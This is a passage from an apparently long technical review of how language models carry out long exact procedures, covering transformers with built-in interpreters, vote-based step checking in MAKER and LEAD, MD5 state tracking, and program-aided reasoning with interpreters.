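This success is evidence against the idea that the transformer design prevents exact execution, at least while the state fits in the context window. It doesn't show that the same training would work in a general language model. MicroPy is a tiny language with a fixed vocabulary, which avoids the problem with tokens that Rahmani found. The model was also trained on up to about 490 billion tokens, an enormous amount for its small size. Xu and colleagues trained only one copy, so it is unclear how reliably this training gives a perfect result.

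### Writing an interpreter into the weights

Researchers can also skip training and calculate the weights that make a transformer run programs. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* did this in 2023 for a simple computer by repeatedly feeding a transformer's output back into it. In March 2026, the company Percepta presented a faster version in *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026). Its transformer's weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language that C and C++ compile to. The model receives a program as text and writes a trace of its execution, using at most five tokens per instruction.

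To read a value from memory, the model has to find the token that stored it. Suppose it needs the value at address i. The construction gives a token that stored something at address j two numbers, 2j and −j², and attention scores it as

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)².

This score is highest when j equals i, and every other address scores at least 1 lower. The model takes only the token with the highest score, so it gets exactly the right value as long as its arithmetic is precise enough to tell the scores apart. Attention in a trained model is rarely this exact.

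Because each lookup uses two numbers, the software can also find the best match without checking every earlier token. Tzamos reports millions of correct steps at more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, and a solution to a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes.

The post's title is a little misleading, because this transformer is not a language model. It has 7 layers and represents each token with only 36 numbers. Tzamos writes at one point that the model "learns" the interpreter, but also describes software that generates the weights. *Loom* (2026), a paper on a similar design, also treats the model as constructed rather than trained. Like the theorems about Turing machines, the result therefore shows what a transformer's design allows, not what training would produce, but it also includes a working and fairly fast example.

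Other projects put the machinery inside a real language model. In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) describe Qwenputer, which adds a complete 32-bit processor to Qwen3.5-4B as extra layers. An extended version, QwenPU, can run a tiny story-writing model as a program, but it uses about 53,000 of the large model's tokens for each token of the story. Chawla and Dhiman also built a different story generator directly into the layers of a smaller Qwen model, which needs only one token per character. The original model only determines whether the user wants a story, much as it would determine whether to call an outside tool, and its layers contribute nothing while the generator writes.

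*Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) compares a built-in skill with a learned one most directly. An AI agent, Claude Code, built new parts into two small Qwen models so that they could add numbers without writing out any steps. The agent could run the models on numbers of up to 12 digits. For comparison, Rivadeneira Quintero fine-tuned the larger model on 25,600 additions of the same sizes.

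| Digits | Built-in addition | Learned addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 100% | 91.5% |
| 13–20 | 100% | 13.0% |
| 21–30 | 100% | 0.0% |

The built-in version works on longer numbers because the agent wrote a general method for lining up digits and handling carries. Fine-tuning only had to produce weights that fit the practice problems. Rivadeneira Quintero acknowledges that the comparison is somewhat unfair to training, since the task asks for only the final number and other training methods generalize better. Fine-tuning did about as well as the agent on several tasks where the test problems were no longer than the practice ones.

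A built-in skill can still contain bugs. These additions can fail when five to eight neighbouring columns each add up to 9, as in 44,444,444 + 55,555,556, because a carry has to travel further than the circuit allows. Random test problems rarely contain such a run. Ordinary software also tends to fail on particular inputs, whereas a learned skill can go wrong on an easy step almost anywhere.

The built-in addition also works only for one exact wording of the question, so it doesn't help when a sum comes up in a word problem. Even with a perfect external calculator for addition and subtraction, the larger model's score on GSM-HARD, a set of word problems with large numbers, rose only from 23.5% to 28.25%.

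## Splitting a procedure into separately checked steps

A model that gets 99.9% of steps right has almost no chance of completing a million steps in a row correctly. Engineers can use ordinary software to manage the model instead of training a more accurate one. The software requests one step at a time, compares several answers and passes the selected one on to the next step. In atomic decomposition, each step goes to a separate call that sees only the method and the current state.

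In *Recursion of Thought*, Lee and Kim (2023) trained GPT-3 to open a fresh context for each part of a problem. To add 408 and 351, the model first opens a context for 8 + 1 and then one for 40 + 35, and the software inserts each answer where the model left off. Although GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at once, it got nearly perfect scores on additions of up to 48 digits and multiplications of up to 16 digits. Lee and Kim also tried prompting without training, but couldn't make it accurate enough. A single problem could contain hundreds or thousands of parts, so each part needed an accuracy above 99.9%.

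### How MAKER works

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that uses voting to get past that obstacle. MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small non-reasoning model from OpenAI, to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without errors.

Each prompt contains the rules, the current position, the last move, and a strategy that works for any even number of disks:

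- If the last move did not move disk 1, move disk 1 one peg clockwise (A to B, B to C, or C to A).
- If it did, make the only legal move that does not involve disk 1.

The software then repeats four operations for every move:

1. It sends the same prompt to the model in several separate calls. Each reply must give the next move and the position that results.
2. It discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and asks again. A position must contain each of the 20 disks exactly once.
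3. It counts every remaining reply as a vote for that move and position together, and keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
4. It records the winning move and copies the winning position into the next prompt.

The first vote uses temperature zero, and later votes use 0.1 to add a little randomness. If every vote used temperature zero, the votes would be nearly identical and counting them would be of little use.

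### Why a lead of three votes is enough

Let p be the probability that a single vote is right. Assume that votes are independent and, as a worst case, that all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. The probability that the right answer wins is then

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

Reversing every vote in a sequence that ends with the right answer k ahead gives an equally long sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the reversed one, because it has k more right votes and k fewer wrong votes. This ratio is the same for every such pair of sequences, so it also gives the odds of the right answer winning.

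When p is 0.999, one vote is 999 times as likely to be right as wrong. With a lead of three, the odds that the decision is right are 999³ to 1, or about 997 million to 1. Over 1,048,575 moves, the expected number of wrong decisions is 1,048,575 ÷ 997 million, or about 0.001, so the chance of a perfect run is about 99.9%.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong decision at one step | Chance of no errors in 1,048,575 steps |
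|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single vote) | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10^456 |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |
| 4 | about 1 in a trillion | 99.9999% |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes a wrong decision about a thousand times rarer, so a procedure a thousand times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. The extra computation is also modest. Three votes settle nearly every step, so the whole puzzle should take about 3.15 million calls, plus calls to replace the replies that the software discards.

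The calculation depends on small steps. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves at the same accuracy per move, only about one list in 22,000 would be free of errors, and the software would have to request a very large number of lists before a few correct ones agreed.

### The run with 20 disks

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on random moves from the puzzle. Small non-reasoning models made about as few errors as some of the more advanced reasoning models, and error rates stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. Among the commercial models, gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest projected total cost. It was tested twice on the same 10,000 moves and got no move wrong both times. From its error rate, the researchers calculated that requiring a lead of three votes would give at least a 95% chance of success.

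The full run was perfect. It would have been perfect even if the software had simply accepted the first answer to get three votes.

Discarding bad replies helped mostly because it removed errors that several votes had in common. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong only once or twice in the whole run. This happened far more often when the researchers counted very long replies and repaired malformed ones instead of discarding them. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one of these long replies, the model treated disk 2 as movable even though disk 1 was on top of it. This produced three legal moves when the strategy should allow only one, and the model kept disputing its own reasoning until it reached the token limit.

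Step 10,241 took 18 votes. An answer only three votes ahead after 18 must have had at least eight against it, which wouldn't happen by chance if every vote had a 0.1% error rate. Something about this position made errors more likely. Peg B held only disk 13, and peg C held disk 14 at the bottom with disks 11 down to 2 above it. The right move was to put disk 2 on peg B. The sample wrong replies treated disk 14 as the top of peg C, because it came first in the list, and moved disk 13 there.

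The way MAKER counts votes helped the right answer. The wrong replies agreed on the move but wrote disk 13 at different ends of peg C's list, so MAKER counted them as two different answers. The software could also have rejected both by checking that the disks on each peg get smaller towards the top, but its filter only checked that no disk was missing or repeated.

The run is strong evidence that a model's error rate needn't limit the length of a procedure if someone can split it into steps that the model nearly always gets right. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model can carry out a long procedure on its own. Every prompt included the strategy, and ordinary software ran the loop, counted the votes, stopped after the last move and passed on the state, so no call had to remember anything from an earlier one. In effect, gpt-4.1-mini correctly answered a million short questions.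 *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a statement from Cognizant, the company behind MAKER, describes the result as the execution of a known plan and names planning as the next thing to work on.

The supplied strategy probably contributed a lot to the success. In Su and colleagues' experiment, software also kept track of the disks, but the models had to find their own strategy and got stuck in loops at 8 disks. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, and say they chose it to test whether model calls can be chained reliably.

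In a preliminary experiment from the same paper, the model itself decides how to split the work. Some calls propose ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems, other calls vote on the proposals, and the process repeats on the parts. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini got every product of two 5-digit numbers right and 95% of products of two 6-digit numbers. That is a big improvement on a single call, but these problems take far fewer steps than a task with a million moves.

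### When voting confirms a mistake

Voting lowers accuracy if the model usually gives the same wrong answer. Suppose it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a right result from 40% to 23%, and a lead of ten reduces it to 1.7%. Aksu (2026) states the general rule in *Odds Law*. As the number of independent votes grows, the majority converges on the right answer if each vote is right more than half the time, and on the wrong one if each is right less than half the time. The threshold of one half applies to two competing answers. With several wrong answers, the right one only has to be the most common.

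Tower of Hanoi suits this approach because none of its steps is especially hard. Pushkin and Abbé found a different pattern in Checker Jumping, where players swap two rows of checkers. Models got most steps right almost every time, but a few steps were very hard. With 12 or more checkers of each colour, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on some of them. One such step is enough to make every run fail, however well the model does on the others.

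In this puzzle, o4-mini usually picks the right move and then writes the new board incorrectly. Voting did little to fix this. With 32 votes per step, the model was nearly as accurate on the whole task as when the researchers told it the move and asked only for the new board. Voting had removed most of the random errors but left the ones the model makes consistently.

Consistent errors reduce the value of votes even when the model is usually right. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper about a mathematics competition for AI systems, gives a formula for this. If the errors of any two attempts have an average correlation of ρ, then N attempts are worth only

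N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as about 2.6. However many attempts there are, they never count as more than 1/ρ, or about 3.3. An obvious remedy is to make the attempts less alike, and Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote. But when *Model Capability Dominates* tested a similar idea, giving each attempt a different problem-solving strategy, it didn't help.

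Reasoning makes a model's errors rarer, but the remaining errors are harder to outvote because they match more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so the weights were the same in both conditions. The models answered each question eight times. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the smaller model matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning for both models and on all five sets of questions. However, the share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% with reasoning, and overall the two effects roughly cancelled out.

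Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers that came with signs of confidence, but none of 280 combinations of method, model and question set was reliably better than a plain majority vote. In Tower of Hanoi, a long reply is suspicious because every step should take about the same amount of work. Althoubi's result is a reason for caution about discarding long replies in other tasks, although whole mathematics problems vary much more than single moves in a puzzle.

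### Starting earlier and looking ahead

Pushkin and Abbé found that splitting the task less finely and letting the model see more of what came before generally made results worse. In one test, models could make as many moves as they wanted in each call before the software restarted them from the latest position, and they did much worse than with one move per call. They also did worse when they had to solve a small version of Checker Jumping, with two checkers of each colour, as a warm-up in the same reply.

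Their method, LEAD, requests one move at a time by default and gives the model more context only when there are signs of an error. The software first prompts the model for the same move several times in separate calls, usually as many times as there are checkers of one colour. If all the replies match, it accepts the answer. Otherwise, it prompts the model to write out the next eight moves, once from the current position and once from the position before it.

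The second of these sequences begins with a move the software has already accepted. If the model makes that move differently this time, the software discards the sequence and requests another. Otherwise, the sequence's second move and the resulting board count as a vote on the current step. The software repeats both requests until one answer leads by three votes.

GPT-5.2's results on its hardest step with 15 checkers of each colour show why this works. Sequences that started at that step got it right 50% of the time, compared with 74% for those that started one move earlier and 100% for those that started two moves earlier. The sequences that started one move earlier also got their first move right 74% of the time, so nearly all their failures must have begun with that move. LEAD discards the sequences with a wrong first move, and almost all the remaining ones get the hard step right.

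Each round of voting then has one vote that is nearly always right and another that is right half the time. The wrong answer can tie but almost never leads, so the right one eventually wins. It isn't clear why an earlier start makes the hard step easier, since the board is the same. Perhaps the model can more easily update a long row of checkers that it has just written.

Pushkin and Abbé give a different reason for looking ahead, which is that a wrong move leads to contradictions a few moves later, and the model may notice them and revise the move. To test the parts of the method separately, they removed the earlier starting point in one version and the extra future moves in another:

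| Model | Checkers of each colour | Full LEAD | No earlier start | No extra future moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 56% | 4% | 32% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 76% | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 100% | 60% | 32% |

With one move per call, o4-mini failed beyond 11 checkers of each colour, even with voting. Both parts of LEAD helped it get further, and the earlier start usually helped more. Oddly, o4-mini did better with 13 checkers than with 12. This also happened when the software used two earlier starting points instead of one, so it may not be chance. Performance seems to depend on which boards come up as well as on their length.

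LEAD looks ahead only when the first replies disagree, so it misses any mistake that the model makes every time. Even if a model gives the same wrong answer only 90% of the time, 17 replies will all agree on it about 17% of the time. This became a serious problem for GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers of each colour, and the researchers had to raise the number of first replies to 70. GPT-5.2 then solved 80% of these puzzles, but each solution took about 43.5 million tokens, or roughly 135,000 for each slide or jump of one checker.

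A simple check might catch many of the errors that voting catches, with far less computation. In the examples that Pushkin and Abbé give, o4-mini leaves a checker out of a long row and GPT-5.2 adds one. Both errors give the new board the wrong length, which a line of code can detect. Pushkin and Abbé used MAKER's voting rule in their comparison but apparently not its filter, which rejects any position with a missing or repeated disk.

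Aksu gives a formula for how much such a check helps. If the check accepts a fraction β of right answers and a fraction α of wrong ones, the odds that an accepted answer is right are β/α times the original odds. Suppose a model gets a hard step right 40% of the time, and the length check accepts every right board and one in ten wrong ones. The odds of being right rise from 2:3 to 20:3, so 87% of accepted boards are right and voting works again. The check helps because its errors are unrelated to the model's trouble counting identical checkers, whereas another vote from the same model usually repeats the mistake.

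Pushkin and Abbé suggest another simple remedy, giving every checker its own number like the disks in Tower of Hanoi, but they haven't tested it.

### A model that carries the state itself

In MAKER and LEAD, the model never has to retain information for longer than one call, or at most eight moves. The MD5 experiment in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* is a much harder test of the model itself, because gpt-oss-120b has to carry four exact numbers through 196 tool calls.

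Two calls set up the calculation and two finish it. Each of the 64 rounds in between takes three calls, which look up constants, combine three of the four numbers and compute a new one. The model then has to rearrange the numbers, labeled a, b, c and d in MD5. The old d becomes a, the old c becomes d, the old b becomes c, and the new number becomes b. New errors were most common in this step. If the model misplaces a number, every later round is wrong, and MD5's design makes it impossible to guess the right fingerprint from a nearly correct calculation.

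The fingerprint was correct in 21 of the 34 completed runs (62%), but in only 20% of all runs if the 71 without an answer count as failures. The true success rate is probably in between, because some of those 71 were aborted development runs, while others stopped early or got stuck in loops. If errors were equally likely at every call, the two rates would mean that the model got between 99.2% and 99.8% of calls right.

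The same model weights did far worse on another company's servers, where 71 of 73 runs gave no answer and the other two gave a wrong one. The two companies' software handles the model's earlier reasoning differently. The paper identifies access to this reasoning as the most important influence on success. Without it, the model usually failed early.

This seems to contradict the finding by Pushkin and Abbé that a model does better when it sees less of its earlier work. The difference is probably due to what the prompt contains. In MAKER and LEAD, the prompt states the whole position, so the model doesn't need its earlier text and may be distracted by it. In the MD5 experiment, no one restates the four numbers or the round number. The model has to work them out from its earlier text, and it has been tracking them in its reasoning. Deleting old reasoning is therefore safe only if something else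 supplies the current state.

### Separating state errors from arithmetic errors

MD5 also lets researchers find the exact cause of a failure, because an ordinary program can calculate the correct inputs and output of every call. If the model sends a wrong number to a tool, that is a state error, while a wrong result from correct inputs is an arithmetic error. The researchers could also put the first wrong value into an otherwise correct calculation to see what fingerprint that one mistake would produce, which let them tell new errors from the effects of an earlier one.

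With exact tools, all the errors were state errors. Arithmetic errors appeared only in the version where a second copy of the model did the arithmetic and settled each operation by a vote of three.

Arithmetic errors typically involved numbers that had grown too large. MD5 keeps every number below 2^32, about 4.29 billion, by subtracting that amount as often as necessary. For a sum of 9.5 billion, the model had to subtract 2^32 twice, but it sometimes did so only once. These errors were fairly random, so a second or third attempt was usually correct, and the vote removed nearly all of them.

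State errors still caused most of the failures. A run failed if the first model had lost track of the state, even when the researchers replaced every wrong arithmetic result with the correct one. The paper describes this version as computing MD5 without exact arithmetic tools, but it doesn't report how many of these runs produced a correct fingerprint. The evidence that voting fixes the arithmetic is therefore better than the evidence that the two models can reliably complete the whole calculation.

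### Who holds the state, and who corrects errors?

All three systems use votes, but on different things:

| System | What holds the state between steps | What can correct a wrong state |
|---|---|---|
| MAKER | Software, which copies it from the winning reply | Votes from separate calls, and a filter for malformed positions |
| LEAD | Software, in the same way | Votes from separate calls, including some that start one or more moves earlier |
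| MD5 with exact tools | The model, in its context | Only the model itself |
| MD5 with a second model | The first model, in its context | Only the first model, since the votes cover just the arithmetic |

In MAKER and LEAD, the model still writes every new position, so it can still make state errors. The software catches most of them because it compares several versions of the position before it uses one. The MD5 experiment has only one version of the state, so there is nothing to compare it with. Neither MAKER nor LEAD can go back once it has accepted a wrong position. LEAD uses the earlier position to vote on the current step, but treats the move it has already accepted as correct.

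*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* argues that people don't need a program to control every step of a long, exact procedure, because a model can manage the procedure itself if it has the right context. The 21 correct runs show that this is possible, but at least 13 others ended in a wrong fingerprint after fewer than 200 steps, so the results don't support relying on this approach when the answer has to be right. MAKER made no errors in a million steps. The tasks and models were different, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

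MD5 would suit MAKER's design well because its state is only four numbers, the message, and the round number. Software could put these in each prompt and choose the round's result by a vote among several model calls. An answer with a misplaced number would usually lose the vote. Because the software would count the rounds, the model also couldn't skip rounds 40 to 47, as it did in seven of the long runs.

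There is more reason to let a model hold the state when nobody can say in advance what the state is. For a puzzle or MD5, a programmer can list every fact that the next step needs. In a legal case or a large accounting job, deciding which facts to pass on is part of the work, and if a prompt left out a needed fact, all the votes would be wrong together. Meyerson and colleagues say it is still unknown which important tasks people or models can split into small enough steps.

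## Letting a computer run the model's program

MAKER takes about three million model calls to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. A computer running the six-line program from the first section solves it in seconds, and the model only has to write the program.

A model that carries out an algorithm itself, with step accuracy p, completes t steps without an error with probability p^t. If it instead writes a program for a computer to run, and the program is right with probability w, its chance of a right answer is w however many steps the program takes. Writing a program is better when p^t is less than w, or equivalently when t is greater than ln(w)/ln(p). A model that gets 99.9% of steps and 80% of programs right would do better to write a program for tasks longer than about 223 steps and to carry out shorter ones itself.

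### One problem, two routes

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) gave Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, a word problem about contact lenses. A box of 90 single-use lenses lasts Pete 45 days and costs $5,451,440, with 10% off. If he buys two boxes, how much does each pair of lenses cost? The researchers had taken a school problem and replaced its $100 price with a large random number.

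The table compares the solution that Codex wrote out in words, what Python would calculate from the same reasoning, and the correct solution.

| Step | Codex, in words | Python, same reasoning | Correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a box after the discount | $4,906,296 | $4,906,296 | $4,906,296 |
| Amount to divide | $4,906,296 (one box) | $4,906,296 | $9,812,592 (two boxes) |
| Number to divide by | 180 lenses | 180 | 90 pairs |
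| Answer | $2,725,849 | $27,257.20 | $109,028.80 |

Codex made three mistakes. It counted the cost of only one box, divided by lenses instead of pairs, and got the division wrong by a factor of about 100. Python would have fixed only the last of these. Codex had also divided by 180 in the original $100 version, so the large number didn't cause it to choose the wrong divisor.

### The first tests, in 2022

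PAL (program-aided language models) puts a few short Python programs in the prompt as examples, without their results. The model writes a similar program for the new question, and Python runs it. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Codex got 72.0% right with PAL and 65.6% with a chain of thought. On GSM-HARD, the version with large numbers, it got 61.2% right with PAL and 23.1% with a chain of thought.

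Gao and colleagues compared Codex's chains of thought for 25 questions in both versions. In 16 cases the reasoning was nearly identical, so most of the drop probably came from arithmetic. But PAL also lost 11 points, and Python doesn't make arithmetic errors, so the large numbers must have made some of the programs worse too. GSM-HARD may also favour PAL slightly, because most of its reference answers came from PAL's own programs with the new number substituted. A program that had reached the original answer by faulty reasoning would then count as right. The researchers checked 25 of these programs by hand and found no such case.

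*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proposed nearly the same method in the same month and reported an average gain of about 12 percentage points. The gains were largest on questions about company finances, which often involve numbers in the millions. On FinQA, one set of such questions, programs raised Codex's score from 40.4% to 64.5%, even though the scoring allowed small rounding errors.

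Voting could not replace the interpreter on FinQA. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 40 chain-of-thought answers raised Codex's score from 63.1% to 78.0%, close to the 80.0% that programs scored with the same voting. On FinQA, voting raised the chain-of-thought score only to 44.4%, probably because Codex got the large calculations right too rarely for a vote to help much.

Better arithmetic explains only part of the gain. When Chen and colleagues used a calculator to correct the sums in Codex's chains of thought, its GSM8K score rose by only 2.3 points, compared with 8.5 when it wrote programs. Part of the benefit seems to come from giving every quantity a descriptive name. In *PAL*, replacing names like `money_left` with single letters lowered the score from 71.8% to 59.0%, which is worse than an ordinary chain of thought. Python runs the program the same way whatever the names are, so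 they must help the model while it writes.

Gao and colleagues also removed the interpreter and had Codex give the results of its own programs. Its score on GSM8K fell to 23.2%, barely above the 19.7% it got with no working. Their conclusion that models can plan a solution but are incapable of executing it goes too far, because the examples in the prompt gave the answer straight after the program, which left Codex no room to write down intermediate values. When it could write them down in a chain of thought, it scored 65.6%.

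### The disputed puzzles with tools

*Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) tested the non-reasoning models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3 and the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 Thinking on the four puzzles from the Apple study. Each model made five attempts at each puzzle size.

Without tools, none of the four models solved Tower of Hanoi with 9 or more disks. When Python ran their programs, all four solved it every time, up to the largest size of 13 disks. The program's output counted as the answer, so the models didn't have to copy out the 8,191 moves for 13 disks, which would have exceeded R1's output limit.

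The effect of using a program is clearer in Blocks World, because some of the programs failed. The table gives the number of successes in five attempts.

| Model and method | 3 blocks | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, by hand | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, program | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen 3, by hand | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3, program | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
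| DeepSeek-R1, by hand | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, program | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking, by hand | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking, program | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A model's success depends on the size of the puzzle when it works by hand, but only on whether its program is correct when a computer runs the program. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3 did better by hand on puzzles with 3 blocks and better with a program on those with 7 or more, as the formula predicts for a model that often writes faulty programs. The reasoning models wrote a correct program every time.

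The results for the other two puzzles are harder to interpret. In River Crossing, only R1's programs succeeded, in four of five attempts at every size from 3 to 13 pairs. But Song and colleagues kept the Apple study's boat sizes, which make the puzzle impossible for six or more pairs. Either the programs used a larger boat or the checking missed illegal moves. Both explanations would also cast doubt on the successes with 3 and 5 pairs.

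In Checker Jumping, every attempt failed, with or without tools. Three checkers of each colour and one empty space allow only 140 arrangements, each with at most four possible moves, so a simple program can search them all almost instantly. That makes it hard to believe the paper's interpretation that the puzzle remains beyond the models' reasoning. The 120 failed programs from four models look more like the result of a fault in the prompt, the answer format or the checking, although the paper doesn't investigate the cause.

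Song and colleagues also tested two methods without an interpreter. In one, the model wrote code and then worked through it by itself. In the other, it could spread its answer over up to five requests and pass notes from one to the next. Neither method ever solved Tower of Hanoi with 9 disks, so the improvement on that puzzle came from the interpreter. The notes did help R1 with Blocks World, where it solved problems with 9 and 11 blocks in four of five attempts.

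### When models choose to write code

A model with an interpreter still has to decide when to use it. In *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI models multiplication problems of increasing size and let them choose between text and code. GPT-4o worked out small products in text and wrote code for very large ones, and got both right. For sizes in between, it often kept working in text and made mistakes. The smaller GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 switched to code much earlier and got every product right.

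A program for multiplying two numbers is a single line, so it is almost certain to be correct. A model should therefore switch to code as soon as its accuracy without code drops at all, but GPT-4o switched too late. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence. That explanation fits the pattern, but they infer it from the model's choices rather than from any measure of its confidence.

A model can call the interpreter and still carry out the search itself. In the game of 24, a player must combine four numbers to make 24. Given 1, 4, 6 and 12, GPT-3.5 wrote a program that tried different orders and operators. GPT-4o-mini instead guessed (6 × 4) − (12 − 1) and used Python only to check the arithmetic. The result was 13, and its next guess came to 25. (One solution is 12 × 6 ÷ (4 − 1).)

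The models always wrote code when "Use code to answer the following question" was added to the prompt, but in this game they often wrote guess-and-check code and did no better than when they answered in text. Across 14 tasks and six models, no method of steering the choice between code and text was always best. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may choose better.

Later studies have found other problems with tool use. According to *The Reasoning Trap*, training a model to reason better also makes it more likely to invent tool calls when it has no suitable tool, even when the training consists of mathematics and involves no tools. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined six models with tools for inspecting images. The models often called a tool and then did not use the result, and a minority of well-judged runs accounted for most of the gain in accuracy.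 Image tools differ greatly from an interpreter, but the finding is a reason not to treat frequent tool calls as a sign of good tool use.

The effect on the reasoning around the code is less clear. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that an interpreter raised accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points but made the models' reasoning shallower. Their errors also shifted from arithmetic to logic. *Dissecting Tool-Integrated Reasoning* reports that tools made reasoning more efficient and reduced overthinking. Both papers may be describing the same change, since a model that leaves calculation to Python has less to write. And if the interpreter simply removed arithmetic errors, logic errors would make up a larger share of the rest. But *From Proof to Program* also found that reasoning became less coherent as models made more tool calls. Harder problems could explain this, because they probably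 lead to both more calls and worse reasoning.

### What an interpreter can't fix

An interpreter runs a program as written, even if the program is wrong. *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Kuka's online guide to the method, reproduces an example that asks for the 50th number in the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it and the first two are 0 and 1. The chain of thought gives 32,432,268,459, but the right answer is 7,778,742,049.

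The program in the guide contains two mistakes, which may be copying errors. One makes it crash, which is fairly harmless because a model can read the error message and try again. The other starts the loop one place too late, which leaves the third number at 0. If only the first mistake were fixed, the program would return 2,971,215,073 with no sign that the answer is wrong. Printing the first few numbers would reveal the problem, and a model can catch many such bugs by testing its program on a small case.

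Tests are less useful when the model has misread the problem. Chen, Ma and colleagues examined 198 failures on questions about financial reports. In 47% the program used the wrong values, in 33% it did the wrong calculation, and in 15% it did both. The other 5% were right answers that the scoring had rejected. With the computer doing the arithmetic, most of the remaining errors involved taking the wrong numbers from the report.

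Some steps also need judgment. One task in *PAL* is to count the vegetables in a list that includes a chair, two potatoes and three fridges. The model writes a program that contains only the vegetables, and Python adds them up. This raised accuracy from 73.0% to 96.7%, but the model still had to decide what counts as a vegetable. For a list of 10,000 unfamiliar items, it would have to make 10,000 such decisions, and Python would only do the addition.

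Software can keep track of the state for a task like this, but the model can still make wrong decisions. In *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026), models played a deduction game with a tool that kept a table of the remaining possibilities. The table reduced wrong deductions overall, but GPT-4o-mini made them at about the same rate with or without it.

The benefit of tools also depends on whether the program or the model runs the loop. A model can compute MD5 with one call to a program that contains all 64 rounds, or it can make the 196 separate tool calls described in the previous section. The second approach still leaves the model with a long procedure to execute, as does calling a tool for every move in Tower of Hanoi, which the model did in the experiment by Su and colleagues. A model can put the loop in a program only if it can specify in advance how each result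 determines the next step.

### Do tools make the gap irrelevant?

Khan and colleagues attribute the collapse in the Apple study to testing models in text alone, and call it an "agentic gap". "Tools Are All You Need", an essay in the workshop proceedings *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), goes much further, arguing that a language model with reasoning tools "is sufficient to create true artificial intelligence". The model would provide fast, intuitive thinking, and the tools might provide the slow, deliberate kind. Guo and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion from their swap experiment and recommend tools for long exact procedures.

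For Tower of Hanoi and long sums, the practical argument for letting a computer run the model's program is convincing. Hardly anyone needs a model to write out 32,767 moves itself. Many models also work inside what the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* calls a harness, the software that calls the model, runs its tools and manages its state, so a test without tools measures only part of the system.

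The stronger claim doesn't follow, because deliberate thinking involves more than calculation. Codex's first two mistakes with the contact lenses came from careless reading, and no tool would have corrected them unless the model had first detected an error. A reasoning model may also write thousands of tokens before it settles on a program. That text is a long series of dependent steps, and an interpreter can check only the parts the model turns into code.

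For work such as checking a thousand contracts against a policy, software can run the loop and call the model once per contract. The model then doesn't have to keep count, but it can still make mistakes on individual contracts. These are ordinary accuracy errors rather than failures to execute the algorithm, and voting or human review may reduce them.

Unlike tool-assisted tests, unaided tests can also distinguish between models that are equally able to write the program. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, all four models had perfect scores on Tower of Hanoi when they used Python, which may show only that they remember a textbook program. Without Python, R1 solved the 7-disk puzzle five times out of five, V3 four times, and the two Qwen models never.

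That difference matters outside puzzles only if it predicts how well models do long work that they can't turn into a program. Dai and Fan found a relationship between counting capacity and METR's longer tasks, but this is only tentative evidence that it does. Stronger evidence would come from testing models on unaided execution first, using the results to predict which will make the fewest errors on long tasks that need judgment, and then checking the predictions.

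## Long tasks done by AI agents in practice

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as editing a file or running a program. The software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. By late 2026, agents were finishing software tasks that take skilled people several days. In the same year, Claude Sonnet 5 usually lost count in rows of more than 89 identical items. Both can be true because a week of human work may contain very few long stretches that the agent has to execute without help.

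### Human time and number of steps

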